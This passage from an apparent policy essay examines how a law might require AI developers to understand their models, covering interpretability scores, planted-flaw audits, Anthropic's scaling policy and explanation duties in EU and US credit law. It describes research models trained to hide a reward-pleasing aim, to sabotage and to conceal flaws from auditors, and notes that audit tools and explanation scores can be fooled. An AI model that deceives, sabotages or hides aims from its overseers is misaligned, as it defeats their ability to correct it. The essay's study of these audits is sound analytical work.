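The obvious remedy is to penalise long explanations. A comment under Hubinger's post reported that Redwood was experimenting with this and was also using an adversary that tried to change the model's predictions by adding back parts listed as unimportant in the explanation. This should get rid of the empty answer. But the drafter would then need to decide how much extra length to accept for one more point of performance, and nobody knows the right amount.

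Hubinger also objected that the score is an average over a set of inputs, so an explanation could score very well while missing a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. He wanted a requirement that left the choice of method open, but causal scrubbing requires one particular form of explanation.

Even a good score would not establish that an explanation is true, because several incompatible explanations can earn the same score. The clearest evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The tool consists of two language models. One turns a list of neuron activities into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural language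 autoencoders*, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstruction no better than guessing the average.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this score doesn't require the description to relate to what the activity means. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how bad the problem could get, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally starts with Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a passage. The researchers trained one tool this way and another on guesses they had told Claude to make false. After training, the normal tool scored 0.70 and the other 0.68. When Claude checked the tools' claims against the passages, it rated 7.6 per cent of the normal tool's claims as plausible and 0.7 per cent of the other's.

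One test passage was about exercises to do after using a squat machine. The normal tool described marketing for rehabilitation equipment, and the other described a book. A rule with a pass mark of 0.65 would have accepted both accounts and rejected the tool that Anthropic trained for its much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. That tool scored only 0.61, even though 64 per cent of its claims about a passage's theme were plausible. The most truthful of the three tools therefore had the lowest score, which is discouraging, although the comparison is rough because the models and training data differed.

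The researchers suggest two possible reasons. First, a few accurate details may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Even when Claude was making up its guesses, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that reconstruction depends mostly on the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last word, and that removing the rest has barely any effect. Second, the false claims may still vary with the passage in a pattern that the second model can learn to use.

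The experiment is limited because "plausible" here means true of the passage, and nobody can check directly what the model was computing. The training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers had Claude end every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the tool learned to drop the sentence within 100 training steps because it took up space and didn't help to rebuild anything. So the score penalizes useless statements, but not false ones that happen to be useful.

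### Finding planted flaws

In a planted-flaw audit, one team would hide flaws in a copy of the developer's model, and the developer would pass if auditors found enough of them. A big advantage of this test is that the team that hid the flaws knows the right answer.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of Claude on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then taught Claude to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. The planted flaw was a hidden aim of pleasing the reward model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams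 of human auditors found it. But all four were looking for the same flaw, so a regulator can't learn from the result how many other kinds of flaw they would have caught.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same flawed model to an AI auditor in 2026. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, which was four to five times better than the alternatives but far below eight out of ten.

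Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test. They produced 56 flawed versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B by training in 14 behaviours, each in four different ways. Some versions flattered every user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it found the flaw 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second AI write many openings for the model to continue, and it did not look inside the model.

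Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. In one of the models biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With each of three other tools, the investigator found it 14 or 15 times.

Anthropic also tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. The automated report alone would have exposed only one saboteur, because the software averaged over thousands of conversations and lost the clear evidence in individual ones.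 The task was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

This audit found every flaw by studying behaviour, and the best tool in AuditBench also relied on studying behaviour. A clause requiring auditors to work "from the model's internal computation" would exclude both. A drafter who mainly wanted to catch flaws might therefore delete those words, but developers could then comply through behavioural testing alone, without having to understand the model.

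A rule would also have to penalise false alarms, since otherwise auditors could pass by reporting every flaw they could think of. False alarms are common in practice. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that had to identify a model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely cleared a model that had no quirk. One AuditBench tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and detection fell to 22.3 per cent.

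Somebody also has to decide what counts as finding a flaw. An auditor who reports that the model "likes chocolate" has noticed a symptom of the flaw that Marks and colleagues planted, but perhaps not the flaw itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader and adjusted its instructions until it agreed with two human graders on 22 reports. That is reasonable in research, but a developer whose release depended on the result would want to know the criteria beforehand. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) shows how a regulator could set them in advance. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw in medical prediction models, fixed the judging rules before any run, required reports in a form that a program could check, and included controls with known answers.

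### How many flaws are enough?

Luck plays a large part in a test that requires auditors to find eight of ten planted flaws. Auditors who find 70 per cent of flaws on average would pass 38 per cent of the time. Those who find half would pass about once in 18 attempts, so a developer that could retake the test often enough would eventually pass.

Suppose the legislature wants to be 95 per cent confident that the auditors detect at least 90 per cent of flaws. If their true rate were exactly 90 per cent, they would find all of $n$ independently chosen flaws with probability $0.9^n$. The test must be long enough to bring this down to 5 per cent:

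$$0.9^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28.4$$

So the auditors must find 29 flaws out of 29. With 28 out of 28 the probability is still 5.2 per cent, which is slightly too high.

The trouble is that good auditors would usually fail. Those with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would find all 29 less than a quarter of the time. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but longer:

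| Flaws planted | Finds needed | Chance that auditors who detect 95% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 23% |
| 46 | 45 | 32% |
| 61 | 59 | 41% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that auditors wrongly flag fewer than 10 per cent of clean models, a regulator would need them to test 29 clean models and flag none.

Existing audits are much smaller than this. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor found three saboteurs out of three, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and an auditor who is good at spotting flattery will probably spot it in all four models that have it, so the models don't amount to 56 independent trials. For a large enough test, a developer would have to train dozens of altered copies of its best model, and someone would have to think of dozens of distinct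 flaws that no published paper had described.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The calculation applies to flaws like the planted ones. Hubinger observed in 2023 that auditing games test the auditors' tools rather than how well anyone understands a particular model. The regulator has to assume that tools which found the planted flaws would also have found any natural flaw in the model the developer wants to release.

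The value of an audit depends heavily on this assumption. If one new model in five has a serious natural flaw, a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed before it is audited. Suppose the auditors never raise false alarms, and they report nothing. If they detect 90 per cent of natural flaws, the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 2 per cent. If they detect 90 per cent of planted flaws but only 30 per cent of natural ones, it falls only to about 15 per cent, and the regulator has learned very little from the audit.

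There are good reasons to doubt that the two rates are similar. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven different methods to train the same three harmless quirks into small models, such as a fixation on submarines in conversations about the military. They tried to make models with the same quirk show it about equally often, so that none would be easier to catch merely because it misbehaved more. The tools still did far better on some of these models than on others. The tools often did worst when the quirk had been blended into the model's ordinary training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise. They also did much worse on models that had picked up a quirk by imitating another model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on using such models as stand-ins for natural ones.

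AuditBench shows how a developer could exploit this. When the researchers planted flaws using documents that described the behaviour, and used the weaker training against confession, their investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22.2 per cent when they used example conversations and the stronger training. A developer that could choose how to plant the flaws could more than double its auditors' score without improving their tools, so the rule would have to specify the method of planting as well as the number of flaws.

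Planting a flaw in a model can also damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The models had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation, and their reasoning no longer looked like the original model's. In a second collection of models, one simple tool worked better the closer a model was to its undamaged original. So artificial flaws aren't always easier to find than natural ones, and a regulator can't correct for the difference just by raising the pass mark. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each altered model for damage, and blending its weights with those of the original to repair some of the damage.

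The most direct evidence comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who chose three tools because all of them had helped auditors find planted flaws, and found that none helped to predict natural behaviour. They attribute this to the fact that a planted flaw often shows up inside the model as something out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread the code, however, the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, and they were plainly visible. The tools usually picked up both the names and the mistake but almost never identified the names as the cause.

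This doesn't prove that the tools would miss a dangerous natural flaw. Misreading a function is an ordinary mistake, and a hidden goal that arose by accident in training might look out of place in the same way as a planted one. Nobody has a collection of natural hidden goals to test this on. Until somebody does, a regulator can use a planted-flaw rule to identify bad auditors, because auditors who can't find planted flaws probably can't find subtler ones either, but not to establish that a model is safe when good auditors find nothing.

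### Naming a technique

The easiest rule to enforce would require developers to use a particular tool. For example, they might have to train sparse autoencoders on every layer of a model and publish the resulting features. An inspector could check this quickly, and a secret string wouldn't help a developer that hadn't done the work. But the rule would measure effort rather than understanding, and its value would depend on how well the tool works.

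In 2024, sparse autoencoders would have been the natural choice for such a test. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had used one to extract many interpretable features from a tiny one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Anthropic then used the technique to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. No other technique had produced such impressive results on a commercial model.

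But that year, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wrote in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the features were awkward for tracing how a model gets from one step to the next, because each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons and the circuits can become too large to follow. They proposed transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer of the network does, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to copy the layer's activity. It is unclear whether a developer that used transcoders would have complied with a rule requiring sparse autoencoders, just as it is unclear whether a toy car breaks Hart's rule against vehicles in the park.

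In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes are simple weighted sums of a model's internal activity, fitted to labelled examples. The team had found fewer practical benefits from sparse autoencoders than it expected, and announced that it would give research on them a lower priority, though it later released a new set for Google's Gemma 3 models.

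Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly in the 2026 audits. Results were weak in AuditBench and in Anthropic's own audit, and Szablewski and colleagues found so little valid signal from the technique that they left it out of their main comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that individual neurons were too muddled to interpret. If that belief was mostly wrong, the technique was solving a smaller problem than they thought.

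A rule written in 2024 would therefore have been outdated within about two years. Developers would still be paying to train sparse autoencoders on every new model, leaving their interpretability staff less time for better work. A developer could comply fully and still understand very little about its models. If it switched to more useful tools instead, it would be breaking the law. The rule was supposed to ensure understanding, but its benefits would have been modest. It would have made developers that otherwise did no interpretability work start doing some, and sparse autoencoders do sometimes find things.

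The regulator could have amended the rule, but it would have struggled to choose a replacement. Natural language autoencoders looked like a good candidate in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that they outperformed sparse autoencoders in an audit. In the experiment a few months later, one of them scored almost as well as normal even though nearly all the text it produced was implausible.

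## What would an open standard of "sufficient understanding" have to specify?

An open standard has to specify what the developer's understanding must be sufficient for. A clause requiring only that "the developer must sufficiently understand the model before releasing it" doesn't depend on any particular technique, but it would be hard to apply because the regulator and the developer might agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the developer had complied.

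To fix this without turning the clause into a rule, the drafter can specify six things: what the developer must understand, for what purpose, who must have that understanding, what evidence counts, how much confidence the evidence must justify, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Completing the clause

The drafter might first specify whether the developer must understand the model's behaviour (what it will do), its mechanism (which internal computation makes it do that) or its training (why the process produced a model of this kind). In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger wanted evaluators to ask whether developers know "what sort of model they got and why they got it", which covers both the training and the finished network. If the clause requires the developer to understand whether the model would deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it, and why,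 a hundred accurate accounts of how the model answers geography questions would not count towards compliance. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough either, because the developer must also know the reason for it. The two sides could still disagree about how deep the "why" should go, since "we trained it to be honest" could count as an explanation.

How much understanding is sufficient depends on what the model will be used for. A developer might know enough about a model to let customers summarise documents with it, but not enough to let it write the code that trains its successor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, treats heavy use of models inside AI companies as a separate danger, because a model there could interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence about their safety. A clause that applies only "before releasing"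 a model would not cover this danger, since the developer could use the model internally for months first. The drafter can cover internal use by requiring enough understanding to judge whether each planned use is safe. The developer can then ignore oddities that don't affect that judgement.

A standard that requires "the developer" to understand a model would have to specify who in the company must understand it. Otherwise, the only person who does might be a researcher who resigned last month, or the explanation might exist only as thousands of pages that an AI wrote and no person has read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of the dangers of its models, includes a review by Claude. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind such assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. The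 drafter could require the developer's staff to be able to explain the model in terms that an outside expert can check.

A law could instead depend on what regulators understand. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses "epistemic" definitions, which would separate well-understood models from poorly understood ones. American chemicals law does something similar. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. Under a similar law for AI, a model would leave the regulated category once regulators understood it well enough, so a developer's own understanding would count only after the developer had shared it with them.

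The drafter must also decide what evidence counts, including whether behavioural testing is enough. Hubinger thinks developers should do plenty of behavioural testing, but that it can't rule out the possibility that a capable model is hiding its aims. The clause could therefore require evidence beyond the model's behaviour in tests, without naming a method. It should probably also require developers to submit unfavourable results, because otherwise a developer could run twenty experiments and submit only the four that went well.

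Confidence is harder to specify. Courts have some established levels, such as "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", but developers tend to invent their own. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims at odds with what the company intended) that nobody has noticed. It bases this conclusion on four claims that are each stated with less confidence, two as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely".

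Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of having hidden bad aims. Two checks each miss such aims 30 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, and both find nothing. If the checks fail independently, both would miss the aims only 9 per cent of the time, and the chance that the model has them falls to about 2 per cent. If they always fail on the same models, the chance is about 7 per cent, the same as after one check. A clause that requires "high confidence" should therefore require the developer to explain why its arguments wouldn't fail together.

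Finally, the standard must say who bears the burden of proof, because evidence about AI models is usually inconclusive. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes a regime in which the Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator at the time, had to show that a firm was at fault before punishing it for breaching one of the regulator's broad principles. If an AI law copied this, the regulator would have to prove that a developer did not understand its model, even though the developer held nearly all the evidence. The standard could instead forbid any use of a model until the developer shows that it understands the model sufficiently. A regulator that can recognise bad evidence but not sufficient evidence would approve almost everything under the first rule and almost nothing under the second, so the burden of proof could easily matter more than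 the other five parts together.

With all six parts in place, the clause might read:

> Before putting the model to any use, the developer must show, with high confidence, that the model will not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it in that use. The developer's staff must be able to explain why in terms an outside expert can check, and their evidence must go beyond the model's behaviour in tests.

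The clause no longer contains the words "sufficiently understand" because the additions replace them. It is still a standard, since an adjudicator has to decide what counts as high confidence and as a good explanation. But the two sides would now argue about the evidence for a particular claim.

### Hubinger's criteria

In 2023 Hubinger listed what a good requirement for understanding models would have to achieve. It should not depend on one method, partly because the best methods might change and partly because more people would accept a requirement that didn't favour one school of research. It should also demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and become stricter as models become more capable.

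The completed clause meets the first criterion. Sparse autoencoders have since gone from a favourite technique to a disappointment in about two years, which suggests that Hubinger was right to insist on that criterion.

It is much harder to tell whether a requirement meets the second. Hubinger doubted that anyone had yet understood a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures. An adjudicator applying an understanding standard would have no clear example of a pass to compare with, unlike a judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care, who has seen thousands of careful drivers.

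To meet the third criterion, the drafter would have to tie the level of confidence to the model's abilities. Hubinger proposed measuring those abilities with behavioural tests, which he trusts more for this purpose than for detecting bad aims. It is difficult for a model trained hard on a task to hide how good it is, because training rewards better performance. Training does much less to expose a model that only pretends to have good aims, because such a model also scores well.

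In comments under the essay, he added that the requirement should rest on worst-case guarantees. A developer that understands a model's average behaviour on a narrow range of inputs is in much the same position as one that has only tested it, because a catastrophe would probably come from an unusual input. The completed clause requires a worst-case guarantee, since one act of sabotage would prove the developer wrong. But a developer can't examine every input, so it would need a general argument about the model, and current methods may not support one. An honest regulator might therefore have to refuse every capable model for years. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should know that the clause could have this effect before adopting it.

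Another of Hubinger's comments suggests a more forgiving standard, which might be acceptable if AI improves slowly enough. Developers would only have to explain failures after they happen. Explaining exactly why every past failure occurred would still be difficult, and a developer that could do it might understand its models well enough to prevent a catastrophe. This standard would be easier to adjudicate because there would be a definite event to explain. Hubinger's reservation was that the world might not recover from some failures.

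People are also good at inventing explanations after the event, and another of Hubinger's suggestions would help expose these. The evaluator picks a behavior of the model, and the developer must remove it only by deleting training data. Almost any developer can train away a particular mistake by adding examples of the correct answer, but to delete the right data it must know what caused the mistake. Hubinger agreed that retraining a leading model would be too expensive, and he hoped someone would find a good approximation.

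An easier check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the failure goes away. Karvonen and colleagues did this by renaming two inputs, after which Gemma almost stopped misreading a function. They didn't have to look inside the model, so a duty to explain past failures wouldn't necessarily lead developers to do interpretability research.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect in February 2026, contains an open standard. It covers four kinds of dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. For each, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer "make a strong argument" that a specified harm will not follow. Earlier versions relied more on lists of required controls, which Anthropic now considers too rigid for future models.

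The wording specifies some of the six parts well. For sabotage, it puts the burden on the developer to argue that its AI systems will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. That claim is definite and its purpose is obvious. The standard also rises with capability, as Hubinger wanted. When sabotage is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the model cannot do. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful analysis of whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

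Anthropic says the argument will "likely" include some combination of restrictions and code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive people. The list doesn't mention interpretability. A developer could make a strong argument about a model it barely understood by showing that the model was too weak, or too closely watched, to do serious damage. This may be good safety policy, but a drafter who wanted to require understanding would have to add a requirement to explain why the model behaves as it does.

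Anthropic does not define "strong", so the wording leaves almost entirely open how much confidence is required. It acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to judge which arguments are adequate, and it hopes that the recommendations will become more specific over time. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. Anthropic also presents the standard as advice for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if competitors don't.

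Precise wording also caused trouble, but Anthropic could fix it. In version 3.0, the strictest recommendations applied once a model could bring about in one year as much AI progress as had typically taken two years between 2018 and 2024. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. The two differ because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the first, and added a worked example to a later version. If developers normally achieve a ninefold increase in effective scale in a year, doubling the rate means roughly an 81-fold increase, because two years of growth multiply together.

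Anthropic clarified the number in less than six weeks. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026, has the same "strong argument" wording and the same admission that views differ.

A clearly worded threshold can still be hard to measure. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a requirement becomes stricter at a capability threshold, the developer and the regulator may disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold, even before they discuss whether the developer understands the model.

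### How vague can a law be?

A company can promise "strong arguments" without much legal risk, but a legislature that punishes people must give them fair notice of what it forbids. In the United States, this requirement comes from the constitutional right to due process. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like.

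Montana's rule that drivers be "reasonable" and "prudent", which Schauer uses as an example of pervasive vagueness, failed as a speed limit for this reason. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court heard the case of a man stopped by an officer for driving at 85 miles an hour. The officer thought this was too fast but gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. A developer could make the same complaint if a regulator rejected its evidence but could not describe any that would pass.

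The developer would probably lose, though. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that courts should tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can study the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. The Court is also more lenient when the penalties are civil. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. But it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. An understanding requirement would resemble those laws, because it would apply to a real model and real evidence.

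Fair notice is a bigger problem when a regulator fines a developer after the event. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation but cancelled the fine because the company had not had fair warning of it. British regulators may face similar limits. Black reports early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against the FSA would expect the regulator to tell firms fairly precisely what to do, even where no detailed rule existed. A law that requires approval before use largely avoids the problem, because the developer learns whether its understanding is sufficient before it uses the system.

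American drafters must also consider who will interpret the open words. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates it with a dispute about energy efficiency. The Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court upheld the department's reading because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable.

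The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves which interpretation of a statute is best, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. If Congress required "sufficient understanding" without elaborating, judges with no training in machine learning could end up deciding what it meant. The majority did say that Congress may leave an agency some flexibility by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". "Sufficient" looks similar, but a developer with good lawyers would dispute that it gives an agency the same flexibility.

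Congress can avoid most of this by expressly authorising an agency to define the term. The authorisation shouldn't be too narrow, because an agency that can only set the number of planted flaws in an audit might not be able to switch to a better test. It shouldn't be unlimited either, because the nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is currently easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices may want to make it stricter. A statute that fixed the purpose, the burden of proof and the level of confidence, and left the agency to specify acceptable evidence, would give it real guidance. The agency might still be slow, since consulting the public on a new regulation can take several months to several years.

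### How standards turn back into rules

An open standard can also lose its openness once officials start enforcing it. Black studied this in British financial regulation, where one of the FSA's eleven broad principles required firms to pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat customers fairly.

The principles let the FSA deal with conduct that nobody had foreseen. Traders at Citigroup wrote a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and the bank then bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million for failing to act with due care and manage its risks properly, and took its £9.96 million profit. An AI regulator would want the same power, because models often surprise the people who write rules about them.

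But the FSA's flexibility was a risk for firms, because a firm that has to work out what "fairly" requires may reach a conclusion the regulator rejects. Black argues that if the regulator punishes every such mistake, firms will demand detailed instructions and principles-based regulation will not survive. AI developers facing large fines would likewise ask which tests the regulator accepts. If the regulator answered with a list of techniques, it would be writing the kind of rule the standard was meant to avoid, probably with less thought than a legislature would have given it.

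Firms may become rigid even without a list. Black describes, as one of several paradoxes of principles-based regulation, how firms that are free to innovate often behave cautiously because they don't know what the regulator will accept. A developer whose evidence passed last year has good reason to submit the same kind this year, even if its researchers have found a better method. Regulators can become cautious too, especially when politicians give them little support for tough action.

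Black doesn't think more precise wording would cure the uncertainty. Very detailed rules have gaps and inconsistencies of their own, and beyond a certain point added precision makes them harder to apply. In her view, a rule or principle is certain when the regulator, the firms and the courts share an understanding of what it means, and they develop that understanding by discussing particular cases. She favours regulators who negotiate first and increase penalties only if a firm still doesn't comply.

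This approach seems fairly practical for frontier AI, since a regulator could talk to every major developer each week. But it works best with firms that mean well and know what is expected of them. Even a well-meaning developer may not know whether it understands its model, and if nobody has ever seen sufficient evidence, neither side can explain what it would look like.

The conversation also requires trust. Black considers this the ultimate paradox, because principles-based regulation can build trust between regulators and firms but won't work unless they already have some. In the abstract of a sequel, *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010), Black writes that the approach's reputation took "a severe battering" in the financial crisis, though detailed rules "did not fare much better". Trust would be especially scarce at the start of an understanding requirement,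 since a legislature would hardly need to pass one if it were willing to take developers' word that their models were safe.

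## What have courts and regulators made of existing duties to explain?

Lawmakers wrote open-ended duties to explain automated decisions long before anyone proposed that AI developers should understand their models, so there is some evidence of how such wording works in practice. In the European Union, courts have had to decide what "meaningful information" about an automated decision means. In the United States, a regulation and its sample forms spell out what counts as a "specific" reason for refusing credit, and bank examiners spent fifteen years asking whether banks' models were conceptually sound. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to be "sufficiently transparent", which is about as vague as "sufficiently understand", but companies don't have to comply with that requirement yet.

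### Meaningful information about a refused contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits the decisions companies can make about people entirely by automated means. A person affected by such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". National data protection authorities enforce this right, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets it when a national court asks.

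In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency replied that its method was a trade secret. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score suggesting very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

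In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law, but left open what it had to disclose. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since. CK sued again, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert said it should disclose her personal data, the formula behind the score, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also said it should provide other scores from a period of about a year, so that CK could check hers.

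The CJEU decided the case in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce. It compared translations of "meaningful", which lean towards "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian, and treated the different senses as complementary. It also considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people can't properly contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, without understanding the reasons for them. The Court concluded that CK was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

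A company therefore can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't avoid the duty by arguing that its process is complicated. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer needs 500 points and has 470. Each extra year at the same address adds 12 points, so she would have passed with three more years there. Living in a different district would have added 40 points. Both statements are true and easy to follow, but the agency might prefer not to mention the district. The Court did not specify how many such facts a company must give.

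The agency could produce either statement by changing an input and rerunning its software, without studying how the software arrived at the score. If a legislature borrowed the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" for an AI law, developers could probably comply through behavioural testing, even though the word "logic" seems to imply more.

The Court also ruled that a country can't decide in advance how to treat trade secrets, as Austria had by generally denying people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. AI developers would surely claim that the internals of their models are secret, and this procedure would let an adjudicator examine them without making them public. But the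 adjudicator would have to understand them, and the Austrian court needed an expert's help even with a credit score.

The right is still in force, and it covers credit agencies as well as the companies that use their scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 judgment about the agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. EU legislators are negotiating further changes to data law, and the law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

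CK's case did make the standard clearer for everyone else. Companies now know that providing a bare formula is not enough and that they cannot rely on secrecy alone to refuse an explanation. But the case took more than five years, and frontier developers release several models a year. If courts clarified an understanding requirement at the same pace, a developer would have replaced the disputed model many times before the final ruling.

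### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American credit law is much closer to a rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of "specific reasons", partly to discourage discrimination and partly so that applicants can correct mistakes. That phrase alone would leave judges to decide how specific a reason must be, but Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official commentary settle much of this in advance. The creditor must give its principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of an internal policy or a qualifying score. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

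The regulation also includes sample forms. One has a checklist of about two dozen reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a space for any others. A creditor that uses the form properly has complied, but it may write its own notice instead. Lawyers call a specified way of complying that is sufficient but optional a safe harbour.

The commentary even suggests how creditors that use points-based scoring can pick their principal reasons. Write $s_j$ for the applicant's points on factor $j$ and $\bar{s}_j$ for the average in a comparison group. The creditor can list the factors with the largest gaps:

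$$g_j=\bar{s}_j-s_j$$

The comparison group can be the applicants who only just passed, or all applicants. The choice matters in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed (gap) | Average of all applicants (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 (15) | 40 (10) |
| Length of employment | 10 | 22 (12) | 28 (18) |
| Existing debts | 20 | 30 (10) | 25 (5) |
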